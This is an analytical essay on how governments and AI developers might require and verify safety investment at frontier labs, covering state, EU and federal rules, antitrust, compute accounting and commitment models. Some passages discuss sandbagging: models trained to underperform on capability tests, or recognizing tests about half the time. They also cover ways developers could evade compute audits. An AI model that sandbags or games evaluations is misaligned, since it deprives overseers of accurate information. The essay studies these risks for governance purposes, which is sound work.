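California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 53 replaced an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Qi notes that SB 1047 would have imposed safety requirements, whereas SB 53 requires disclosure without testing whether a model is good enough.

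The duty to follow the framework still matters, because companies previously faced no penalty for breaking their promises. In August 2025, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, and it risked only embarrassment. California's attorney general could now seek up to $1 million for a similar breach. However, that is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the main duties, and a few weeks' lead over a rival is probably worth far more.

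A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, and it didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause that month. A developer that put the invented ECI formula in its framework would have to obey it, but its rivals wouldn't have to adopt the formula, and the developer could later remove it.

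New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois also has a law, SB 315. None of the three appears to require developers to spend a set share of their money or computing power on safety.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models go further. They are strictest for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the EU presumes to pose a systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

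The EU also comes closest to regulating safety investment. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which has them promise appropriate staff, money and computing power to the people who manage systemic risks. The code doesn't say how much is appropriate, so the promise has much the same weakness as a promise to invest "adequately" in safety. The EU's rules also let a developer release a model elsewhere first, which Qi counts among the limits of any regional standard. Another limit is vagueness, because a quality standard may in practice work like a waiting period if officials can't define precisely what a model has to achieve.

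### The White House Accord

The US federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

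President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It isn't legally enforceable, though its text allows the measures to become law later. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

On December 3, the companies met administration officials and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
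|---|---|
| **December 31, 2026** | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| **January 31, 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| **January 31, 2027** | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make compliance with the Accord easier to check, because it is easy to tell whether a company has an auditor on January 1. But a company that misses a date faces no penalty. The order is a little odd, since the auditors arrive a month before the standards they will presumably check companies against. And a company could meet every deadline without giving any more of its computing power to safety, because the Accord covers supervision rather than investment.

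Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, welcomed the Accord but doesn't think promises are enough. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he thinks one company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. The leading companies also did not all slow down in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic put off a training run planned for November, but Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18, by the count in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

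### The proposals of November 30

Amodei published his outline for a federal law on November 30. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a detailed account of its five parts, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and not only before release. They would also have to report serious incidents.
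- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every company would have to admit embedded evaluators, under a system similar to bank supervision.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
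- Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds if safety hadn't improved to match.

The last part is an if-then commitment backed by a government. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power, but he gives no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. The agency would also have to decide how much safety improvement matches a given gain in capability, which is the hardest part of any such formula. Companies would follow a rule, but the officials applying it would keep a great deal of discretion.

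Diario TI's account of the law mentions no minimum share for safety spending. A developer that found inexpensive safeguards could comply while spending very little, which is sensible if the safeguards work. But if the tests missed a problem, there would be no required minimum to keep the developer looking for it.

Qi's warning about waiting periods applies only partly to the 60-to-90-day period, because the developer could keep doing safety work on the new model rather than freezing it completely. But if the period started only when all training ended, a developer in a hurry would have a reason to cut short the final stages, which often include training the model to behave safely. The law could avoid this by letting safety training continue without restarting the period.

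Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause even if they followed the new rules. That liability preserves some incentive to do more than the minimum, at least where victims could sue and the company could afford to pay.

Hours after his essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* quotes their call for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Such a limit goes further than a formula for safety investment because it would apply however much a developer spent on safety.

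OpenAI had already asked Congress for mandatory national rules in September. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wanted requirements based on capability, including independent assessments and evaluations before deployment. Two close rivals are now asking for laws that would bind them both, as one would expect if each would accept a limit that also applied to the other. But a company risks little by asking for a law that may never pass.

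Such a law has become more likely but is far from certain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says that federal legislation has largely stalled under Republicans, who follow Trump in resisting regulation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto a bill, and he argues that strict rules would help China catch up. Amodei would address this by combining the rules with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which he says would preserve enough of an American lead for companies to develop their models more carefully.

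Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) cites safety experts who say his plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. It also describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Under a ban, how much of their computing power developers should devote to safety would matter much less, though they would still have to make the permitted systems safe.

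### Why developers can't simply agree among themselves

Developers could in principle sign a contract with each other instead of relying on legislation. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise to delay new models or cap the computing power for capability research limits competition over what customers pay for.

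A safety motive may not do much to protect an agreement between competitors. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe. It had held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal approval from officials doesn't make an illegal agreement lawful, so a White House ceremony offers little protection.

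There is good reason for this suspicion. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to hold back devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. AI developers could likewise use a safety agreement to protect each other from having to spend more, for instance by treating a low minimum share as a maximum.

No court has decided whether a pacing agreement between AI developers would be illegal, and much would depend on its terms. Sharing test methods or warnings about security flaws carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. A developer can announce a policy of its own, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. Rivals are also allowed to lobby together for a law that restrains them all, and if Congress passes one, obeying it wouldn't be a private agreement. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from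 antitrust law, ideally with an official who checks that they aren't a cover for something else.

Qi sees a deeper conflict between antitrust policy and safety. In the release-timing model, each additional developer makes everyone release earlier, so breaking up a concentrated industry makes its products less safe. This result depends on the assumption that all developers except the first split a fixed remainder of the market. As their number grows, coming second is worth less, which increases the incentive to hurry. In Polborn's model, by contrast, adding competitors beyond the second reduces recklessness. The theory is too unsettled to justify protecting large developers from competition for the sake of safety.

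### Do common rules protect the companies that are already ahead?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, thinks Amodei's plan would protect frontier companies from new competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that these companies can afford large legal teams, so rules aimed at them let them write the terms and then shut newcomers out. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

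The usual reply to Le Pogam, that such laws leave small companies alone, is only a partial answer. Amodei's proposals cover only frontier developers, and SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, so both put little burden on a startup that builds products on another company's model. But the company that most needs protection from the incumbents is one about to reach the frontier, and it would become subject to these rules just as it became a serious rival.

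The burden on that company depends on how the rules are designed. Suppose testing and audits cost $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a challenger that earns $500 million, but only 0.04% for an incumbent that earns $50 billion. A minimum share of computing power avoids this bias because it takes the same fraction from both. The invented formula can even favor the challenger if it uses each developer's own score rather than the frontier score.

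Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. This is a fair criticism of a plan that lets an agency set the thresholds, since the largest companies would have the most money and expertise to influence where it set them. A numerical formula in the statute would give officials less room to favor anyone. Incumbents would then focus their lobbying on the legislature, where newcomers and the public could at least see the formula and argue about it.

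## Can capability and safety effort be measured well enough?

A statutory formula limits officials' discretion only if someone can measure its inputs. To apply a rule that ties safety investment to capability, officials need to know how capable a developer's models are and how much the developer does to make them safe. The developer produces most of the data on both, and it owes less if its models look weak and spends less on compliance if its safety effort looks large.

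### One score for many abilities

The ECI works because models that do well on one difficult test usually do well on others. A single number can therefore summarize many results, and one bad benchmark has a limited effect on it. But the number hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Zvi's *AI #197* describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as more intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness. That is one reviewer's impression, but a general index would average such changes, even though a regulator might care only about the gain in intelligence.

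The AI Futures Project suggests focusing the index on risky capabilities, such as automating AI research. That would track the danger more closely, but the score would use fewer tests, so each flawed test would distort it more.

Tests also lose precision as models approach full marks. Take an invented conversion from p, the fraction of problems a model solves, to index points:

index points = difficulty of the test + 10 × ln(p / (1 − p))

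A model that answers one more question in a hundred correctly gains 0.4 points if it improves from 50% to 51%, but 7 points if it improves from 98% to 99%. Under the invented formula for safety investment, a 7-point gain raises the required share by 3.5 percentage points.

Errors in the test can have the opposite effect. On a test without errors, models that solve 95% and 99% of the problems score 16.5 points apart. If a faulty answer key rejects correct solutions to 5% of the problems, the gap shrinks to about 5.4 points. Combining many tests reduces both effects, but less so for frontier models, because only the hardest tests still separate them.

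The people who run an index can remove faulty problems and add harder tests, but then they have to re-estimate old scores. If a developer budgets for a score of 172 and a new estimate puts the same model at 174, the developer's required share rises from 8.5% to 9.5%. A rule could avoid this by freezing the list of tests, but the tests would soon be too easy. The best compromise is probably to schedule updates and announce them early enough for developers to adjust their budgets.

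On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Even if he is right about exact scores, some rules can tolerate the error. If a model's true score is 204 and the index shows 206, the hypothetical formula sets its developer's requirement one percentage point too high. But an if-then commitment triggered at 205 would bring in all its safeguards too early, or too late if the error ran the other way.

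### Models that outsiders can't test

Public scores leave out models that developers use internally. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress hadn't sped up, apart from one jump at Mythos, but the internal models ruled that out.

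The range is still wide. If the earlier pace was 14 points a year, the invented formula would raise the required safety share by between 9 and 21 percentage points a year.

A rule that counts only released models also rewards secrecy. If progress runs at 14 points a year, a developer that withholds its best model for four months hides nearly 5 points and lowers its required share by 2.3 percentage points. Meanwhile, it can use the model to speed up its own research.

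Measuring effort that includes internal models requires companies to give outsiders access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers, but redacted much of the result. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup in AI development could show others how to go faster.

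That is a fair reason to hide the methods, but a formula can be applied without them. An evaluator could certify that a developer's best internal model scored 181 without explaining how anyone built it. Rivals would still learn how far behind they were, which in Armstrong's race model makes them more reckless unless a rule binds them.

### Failing on purpose

Developers have usually wanted high capability scores because they sell models, but a formula that ties safety investment to those scores gives developers a reason to want low ones. For a released model, these motives conflict, since a company can't easily advertise a score of 174 and report 165 to its regulator. Companies don't advertise internal models, so for those only the motive to score low remains.

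A halfhearted test produces a low score without fraud, because results depend on how long the model gets to work, which tools it has and how carefully the testers write their instructions. Even honest evaluators may be under pressure to find a model harmless, as Anthropic's reportedly were under its old pause clause.

A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger a duty, a practice called sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model a little further on the tasks it seems to fail, because a model with a hidden ability should improve much faster than one learning from scratch. AI auditors could also search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging.

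Both checks require very deep access, including permission to retrain the company's most valuable model. Retraining itself improves the model somewhat, so auditors would have to judge how much improvement is suspicious. Neither check detects a halfhearted test unless the auditors run the tests themselves.

A model may also underperform on a test of dangerous abilities because it recognizes the test, even when everyone at the company wants an accurate result. According to Rodriguez, GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

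Zvi reports that OpenAI has suggested a different measure for pacing, the perplexity of its base models. A base model has been pretrained but hasn't had the later training that makes it an assistant, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text. Sandbagging is probably harder at this stage, because the model hasn't yet been trained in how to behave. But base-model perplexity doesn't measure what later training adds. To compare companies, evaluators would also need a common set of texts that no model had seen and a way to correct for differences in how models divide text into units.

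### What counts as safety research?

Measuring effort looks easier. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as quantifiable and says that outsiders can verify its amount and allocation now or in the near future. But establishing what the computing hours were used for is much harder than counting chips and hours.

Research on getting a model to do what its user intends makes the model both safer and easier to sell. A method for finding errors in a model's reasoning can expose deception but also help engineers produce better training data. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. A regulator will also know less about any project than the company does.

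Suppose a company uses 6% of its research computing power for pure safety work, 74% for pure capability work, and 20% for mixed work that serves both purposes. If a rule requires at least 25% for safety, the company already complies with 26% when mixed work counts, but has only 6% when it doesn't. Excluding mixed work prevents the company from complying just by relabeling it as safety, but also gives the company less reason to do it, and some of it may be the most useful safety research available.

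Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in accounting for computing power create loopholes. They want standards that are harder to game but don't discourage developers from reducing risks. These two aims conflict whenever a safety measure also makes a model more useful.

The meaning of a percentage also depends on the total it is taken from. Anthropic's 6% was a share of the computing power it used for AI research. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported the company's figures as 6% to 12% of its "computing resources" going to safety monitoring, which changes both the total and the activity being measured. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the company's spending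 on computing power in the first half of 2026. If research takes about two thirds of the company's computing power, 6% of that share is about 4% of the total.

### Publishing the work

The AI Futures Project wants to avoid the argument over definitions by requiring companies to publish whatever work they count toward the safety minimum. Suppose a new training method gives a company an advantage only if its rivals don't have it. If nobody checks what counts as safety, the company can label the method safety work, meet its minimum and keep the advantage by keeping the method secret. Having to publish the method would remove that advantage, so the company would have no competitive reason to choose this work over real safety research.

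In practice, publication probably removes most of the gain, but not all of it. The company with the most chips may benefit more than its rivals from a published method, and foreign developers can read it too. In Gan's model of two countries, halving the rate at which ideas spread from the leader gives the leader almost three more months before its rival catches up. A publication rule that let capability research through would spread ideas faster and shorten that lead. This is a good reason to start with a small minimum, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

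A publication requirement also makes safety research less relevant. A company won't let safety researchers use the code behind its best model if they have to publish that code. The researchers may have to work with older or simpler systems, and a safeguard that works on those may fail on the best model, where it is needed.

The AI Futures Project's compromise is to publish all results and most code, with pre-approved exceptions for things like code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any progress on capability was published. The group isn't sure this is the best design, and each exception restores some of the secrecy that made relabeling worthwhile.

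It considers another approach competitive, in which the safety work would stay inside the company. Auditors would check that the work was really about safety and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its own models. The government would then adjust the minimum to allow for that gain. This keeps the research relevant, but it brings back the judgment that publication was meant to avoid.

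### Spending is not safety

A company could publish a lot of weak research. It could also meet its minimum with a few enormous, unnecessary experiments, since running chips is easier than finding good research questions. Even without deliberate waste, extra computing power probably brings diminishing returns, as Gan assumes.

Staff time has similar problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, through new hires and transfers from other work. The increase is probably good news, but it doesn't show how much safer the models became. A workweek may also produce more research now than it did in the spring, because by OpenAI's estimate, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March.

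Lower spending can be a sign of success. If engineers cut a monitor's share of a company's computing power from 4% to 1% and it catches just as much, the models are as safe as before, but measured effort has fallen by 3 percentage points. A minimum share would make the company spend the savings on other safety work, which would be wasteful unless it had good projects to fund.

Rules are based on spending anyway because nobody can count the catastrophes that research prevented. A minimum share of spending is better understood as a way to ensure safety researchers have resources than as a measure of what they achieve.

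### Keeping accounts of computing power

Dean and Larsen describe how a company could account for its computing power in four steps: logging, classification, disclosure and an outside audit.

The company first logs every job run on its chips and measures each in GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Each entry records the type of job, who started it, which chips it used and when. Entries for research jobs must also include the code and datasets. When a model answers requests, the log records the model, the amount of text it processed and, unless the customer's data is exempt from storage, the transcript. Links between entries let an auditor trace an experiment back to the AI agent that launched it.

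The second step begins with weighting the chips, because new chips do more computation per hour than old ones. Dean and Larsen suggest converting everything into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. This conversion can introduce errors. Suppose safety research runs on H100s and capability research runs on an equal number of new chips, each equivalent to three H100s. Capability research then uses 75% of the computing power, but if the company counts each new chip as only two H100s, it reports 67%.

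The company then classifies each job, using AI and human reviewers. Any job that improves capability counts as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Dean and Larsen admit that capability work is hard to define precisely. They think the exact line matters little as long as nothing outside that category advances capability much. Idle chips get their own category, which covers spares, downtime and new equipment not yet in use.

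Their example accounts look like this:

| Use of computing power | No pacing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability research** | 64% | 19% |
| **Customer traffic later used for training** | 2% | 1% |
| **Other customer traffic** | 19% | 51% |
| **Monitors that check for misuse** | 4% | 11% |
| **Research with little effect on capability** | 4% | 11% |
| **Idle** | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen's capability totals of 66% and 20% appear to be the sums of the top two rows. Capability's share falls by 46 percentage points, of which 32 go to customers and 14 to monitors and other research.

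The company would publish such a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its chip conversions and an estimate of its error. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had classed as having little effect on capability, drawn at random in proportion to the computing power they used. If 10% of the computing power in that category belonged to capability research, the sample would include at least one mislabeled project 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45% for one report but about 95% over five. Readers would still have to recognize from the company's description that a project was mislabeled.

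Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to carry penalties for misreporting. It could begin as part of a company's framework under SB 53 and later move into its financial reports, which currently reveal much less. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's filing treats its computing power as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how the company divides it.

In the last step, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that the auditor has to establish both that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims and that the company isn't using hidden ones. Even rules that aren't about computing power need this check, because a company could obey a nine-month lag on every chip it had declared and run its newest model on others.

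### The loopholes and the 6% error

Dean and Larsen list seven ways to defeat their basic scheme and single out two that a company could drift into without explicit deception: using outside computing power and misclassifying capability work. A developer might buy research from a contractor whose chips aren't in the accounts, or give borderline projects the convenient label each time. They would have companies state in each report that they do neither. Executives could still lie, or staff could conspire without telling them. But chief executives who are held responsible for false reports have a strong reason to investigate their own companies.

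Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies much more reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate, not the result of a trial, and they are not very confident in any particular detail of their plan.

How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is relative to the reported figure, a company that reports 15% for capability research uses at most about 16%, which is harmless. If it means 6% of the company's total computing power, the same company could be using 21%, or 1.4 times what a 15% cap allows, and a reported safety share of 5% could actually be zero. In that case, the accounts would work reasonably well for enforcing a 25% minimum but would be nearly useless for a 5% pilot, unless the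 company also had to publish the work.

Countries checking on each other lack the employee's access and government legal powers that a domestic auditor has. In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for such checks aren't ready to deploy. A treaty signed now to pause training would probably have to shut down data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites.

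### More chips, less time

Even accurate accounts of how a company divides its computing power become less useful as that power grows. If a company's computing power doubles every six months and it cuts the share for capability research from 66% to 20%, that research will be back to its original number of GPU-hours in about ten months. The company will still be progressing more slowly than it would have without the cut, but the low share can make it look as if it is doing less capability research than before.

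In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the same growth shortens the time to respond to cheating. Computing power in the model quadruples every year, which doubles the speed of research. A country that starts cheating a year into an agreed pause can therefore do research twice as fast as it could on the first day. Its catch-up time falls only from 12 months to 8.6, because most of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and more chips don't speed that up. A rival that keeps pace through its own research alone needs 6 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day, and 3.3 if it starts a year later.

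An inspection standard that was adequate on the first day can fail later even if no one relaxes it. Suppose inspectors promise to find any breach within a year. If a country starts cheating in month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have kept their promise, but the cheater overtook the paused leader more than a month earlier.

Gan measures monitoring by the number of times a month that inspectors would, on average, detect an ongoing breach. With the payoffs from the earlier example (2.5 for keeping the pause, 3.2 for undetected cheating and 1 for an open race), deterring a breach requires

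monitoring = ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] / months needed to catch up

The required level of monitoring is 0.032 at the start and 0.067 after two years. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause and loses 27 for each unit of monitoring, so neither will agree to more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. The requirement exceeds that limit once catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which is why the agreement lasts only about 19 months.

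Deterring a breach is also a weaker goal than stopping it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway gets away with it 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take a monitoring level of 0.19 even on the first day, about three and a half times what the countries will pay for.

Delays shorten the agreement further. If a country needs two months to restart its own program after detecting a breach, the agreement holds only until month 11 instead of month 19. The result is the same if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. Cheaper monitoring helps most when rivals are close. If the rival has as much computing power as the leader, an agreement cannot begin at the original monitoring cost but can at half that cost.

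The countries can also extend the pause by verifying that they do equal amounts of safety research. In the model, this makes cooperation safer, so both have more to lose by cheating, and the agreement lasts until about month 25. The benefit disappears if the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by more than about 27%. Inspectors would also face the same classification problem of telling safety research from capability research, while working between governments that don't trust each other.

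Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The shrinking time to respond depends less on those choices than on the growth of computing power, and it matters only if being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In the main example, a country that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still completes the transition first. The country therefore gains nothing by cheating if only finishing first counts.

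The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that opening data centers to them exposes no secrets. Anthropic's redactions suggest that the second assumption would fail even between companies in the same country. Gan expects that adding repeated renewals to the model could make an agreement easier to sustain, while adding false alarms, or investment in chips that responds to the agreement, could make it harder.

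## What is lost by fixing the formula in advance?

A formula can fail even when every measurement behind it is accurate, because its drafters must guess how much safety work each level of capability will require. Nobody knows which work will help, when it will become possible or what it will cost.

Suppose a developer's best model reaches 185 on the ECI, so the invented formula requires it to use 15% of its research computing power for safety. Its most urgent problem is that thieves could steal the model's weights. Fixing this takes security engineers and months of tedious work but very few chips, so most of the 15% goes to experiments that nobody thinks are important. The next year, its researchers find a training method that seems to make models far more honest, but a proper test would take 40% of the computing power for three months. The formula allows this but doesn't require it, and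 the developer can't get back the chip time it wasted the year before. With discretion, it could have used 5% in the first year and 40% for the test in the second.

A rule that measures safety investment as a share of computing power also leaves out some valuable precautions. The AI Futures Project mentions that companies could agree to use AI algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. The extra computing power these algorithms need would probably count as capability research, so a developer that used them would still have to devote the full required share to safety.

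A developer that commits to a rule now may be stuck with a mistake it could have avoided by keeping its discretion for a year and learning more. But developers may not be able to agree on a common rule next year, because one that pulls ahead in the meantime has less reason to sign.

The argument also holds only if people use their discretion well, which the invented budget meeting gives some reason to doubt. How much freedom a rule should leave depends on how useful the decision-maker's information is and how tempted they are to misuse that freedom.

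### A minimum with freedom above it

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyzes this trade-off for a person who tends to save too little and will only later learn how urgently they need money. Because nobody else can check that need, a contract can't make the required savings depend on it. The person can only rule out some of their own options beforehand. Ruling out all but one prevents overspending but leaves no way to respond to a real need.

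Under fairly general conditions, the best arrangement sets a minimum amount the person must save and lets them save more. Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to government spending, compulsory schooling and choices that benefit other people. They don't discuss AI, but a developer whose safety work mostly protects others is in a similar position. The example below is an analogy with invented numbers.

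Let s be the developer's safety share, and let θ be the value of capability work that year, which only the developer knows. Society wants the share that maximizes

θ × ln(1 − s) + ln(s)

The developer gives safety a smaller weight, β, and maximizes

θ × ln(1 − s) + β × ln(s)

The best share for society is 1/(1 + θ), but the developer would choose β/(θ + β). Suppose that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4, and that β is 0.8. The best minimum is then 23.1%:

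| Value of capability work (θ) | Best share for society | Developer's free choice | Choice under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 33.3% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| **3** | 25.0% | 21.1% | 23.1% |
| **4** | 20.0% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

Society never wants a share below 20%, so nothing the developer knows could justify 16.7%. The best minimum is higher than 20% because it also has to work for less extreme cases. It equals the share society would want at the average θ among the cases where it binds, here two thirds of the total. Rigidity causes a loss when θ is 4, because the developer has to give 23.1% although both it and society would prefer 20%.

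The more a developer undervalues safety, the less freedom it should have. If β is 0.6, the best minimum is 25%, and the developer would never exceed it, so the minimum is in practice a fixed share. If competition makes developers care less about safety, that is a reason for a stricter rule.

A simple minimum isn't always best. Suppose a rule also bans shares between 24% and 28%. A developer that wanted 27% would move up to 28%, and one that wanted 25% would move down to 24%. The ban can help if moves up are much more common than moves down. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, also corrected two of the original results. They showed that the best arrangement can include what economists call money burning, in which someone gives up resources that no one else receives. For instance, a developer might be allowed to go below the minimum if it left some of its chips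 idle, which it would do only for an unusually strong reason.

The analogy also depends on a regulator knowing how often each situation occurs and how much the developer undervalues safety. Nobody has either number for AI. A minimum set for ordinary conditions may be far too low in an emergency. If an emergency made 60% the best share for society, a developer with a β of 0.8 would choose about 55% voluntarily, but one with a β of 0.2 would stay at the 23.1% minimum.

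### A costly way out

An escape clause also makes a rule less rigid, by suspending it under stated conditions. In 1992, the economist Susanne Lohmann analyzed a related arrangement for central banks, in which a government appoints a central banker who is especially averse to inflation. This keeps inflation low on average, but the banker does too little to help the economy after a shock. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, although using it would do the government some harm. The banker can ignore this threat after a small shock, when the harm would outweigh the benefit of dismissal, but gives way after an extreme shock, when it would not.

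The penalty for overriding the formula has to be high enough to deter the developer in ordinary years, but low enough that it will still act in an emergency. Suppose, again by analogy and with invented numbers, that a developer would gain 2 in an ordinary year by ignoring its safety formula, while society would lose 5. Occasionally there is an emergency, such as a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals, when lending out the chips set aside for safety research would be worth 8 to the developer and do little harm. If the penalty is 5, the developer overrides the formula only in the emergency. If it is 1, the developer overrides the formula every year, and if it is 10, never.

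A fixed penalty for overriding the formula works only as long as the developer gains more from overriding it in an emergency than in ordinary times. If a close race raises the ordinary gain from 2 to 6, the developer gives in to temptation and overrides the formula then too, because the penalty is the same with or without an emergency.

In a later article, Lohmann argues that overriding an institution usually carries a political penalty, but a limited one. Some breaches damage the institution's credibility, while others go unnoticed or don't bother anyone enough to object. The penalty therefore depends on the audience. Anyone could see that xAI had exceeded its own limit on lying, but too few people with influence over the company seem to have minded.

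An escape clause can also help cause the situation that triggers it. If investors expect a country to abandon a fixed exchange rate, they demand higher interest rates, which make the exchange rate more expensive to defend. A clause that depends on rivals' conduct, like OpenAI's clause for adjusting its requirements, carries a similar danger. A rival that expects a developer to use the clause may cut its own safeguards first, which gives the developer grounds for using it. A safer clause would depend on events that developers can't cause, and would let someone outside the companies decide whether to use it.

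### Choosing a share before knowing what works

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a regulator loses by fixing shares of computing power before it knows how safety research works. The model has one developer and covers the takeoff in the AI Futures Project's hypothetical case, which begins at the Automated Coder milestone and lasts 18 months at full speed. The developer's total computing power doubles every six months, with 50% going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

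Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later moment. In the main version,

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)]

The danger at a given level of capability halves with each 0.69 units of knowledge. Each halving takes about eight months at a 5% share, six months at 15% and five months at 25%.

A regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers can lose services worth at most 11.5% of what they would have received during an 18-month takeoff, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

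The regulator also has to decide who gives up computing power. If it comes from customers, they lose services immediately, but better models arrive on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that this research will free up after the takeoff. In Gan's main case, a percentage point taken from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than one taken from customers.

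Whether that is worth the delay depends on how much of the freed computing power customers can use. If they could use more than 63.5% of the total after the takeoff, and capability research starts with no more than 64%, it is better to take computing power for safety work from customers alone. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. Anthropic's filing implies that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That includes free users and internal use as well as research, but Gan takes it as a reason to fund more safety work from capability research.

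If customers provide all the extra computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to the following levels:

| Limit on lost customer services | Constant safety share | Share that varies over 12 stages |
|---|---|---|
| **11.5%** | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| **34.5%** | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| **69.1%** | 31.2% | 30.0% |

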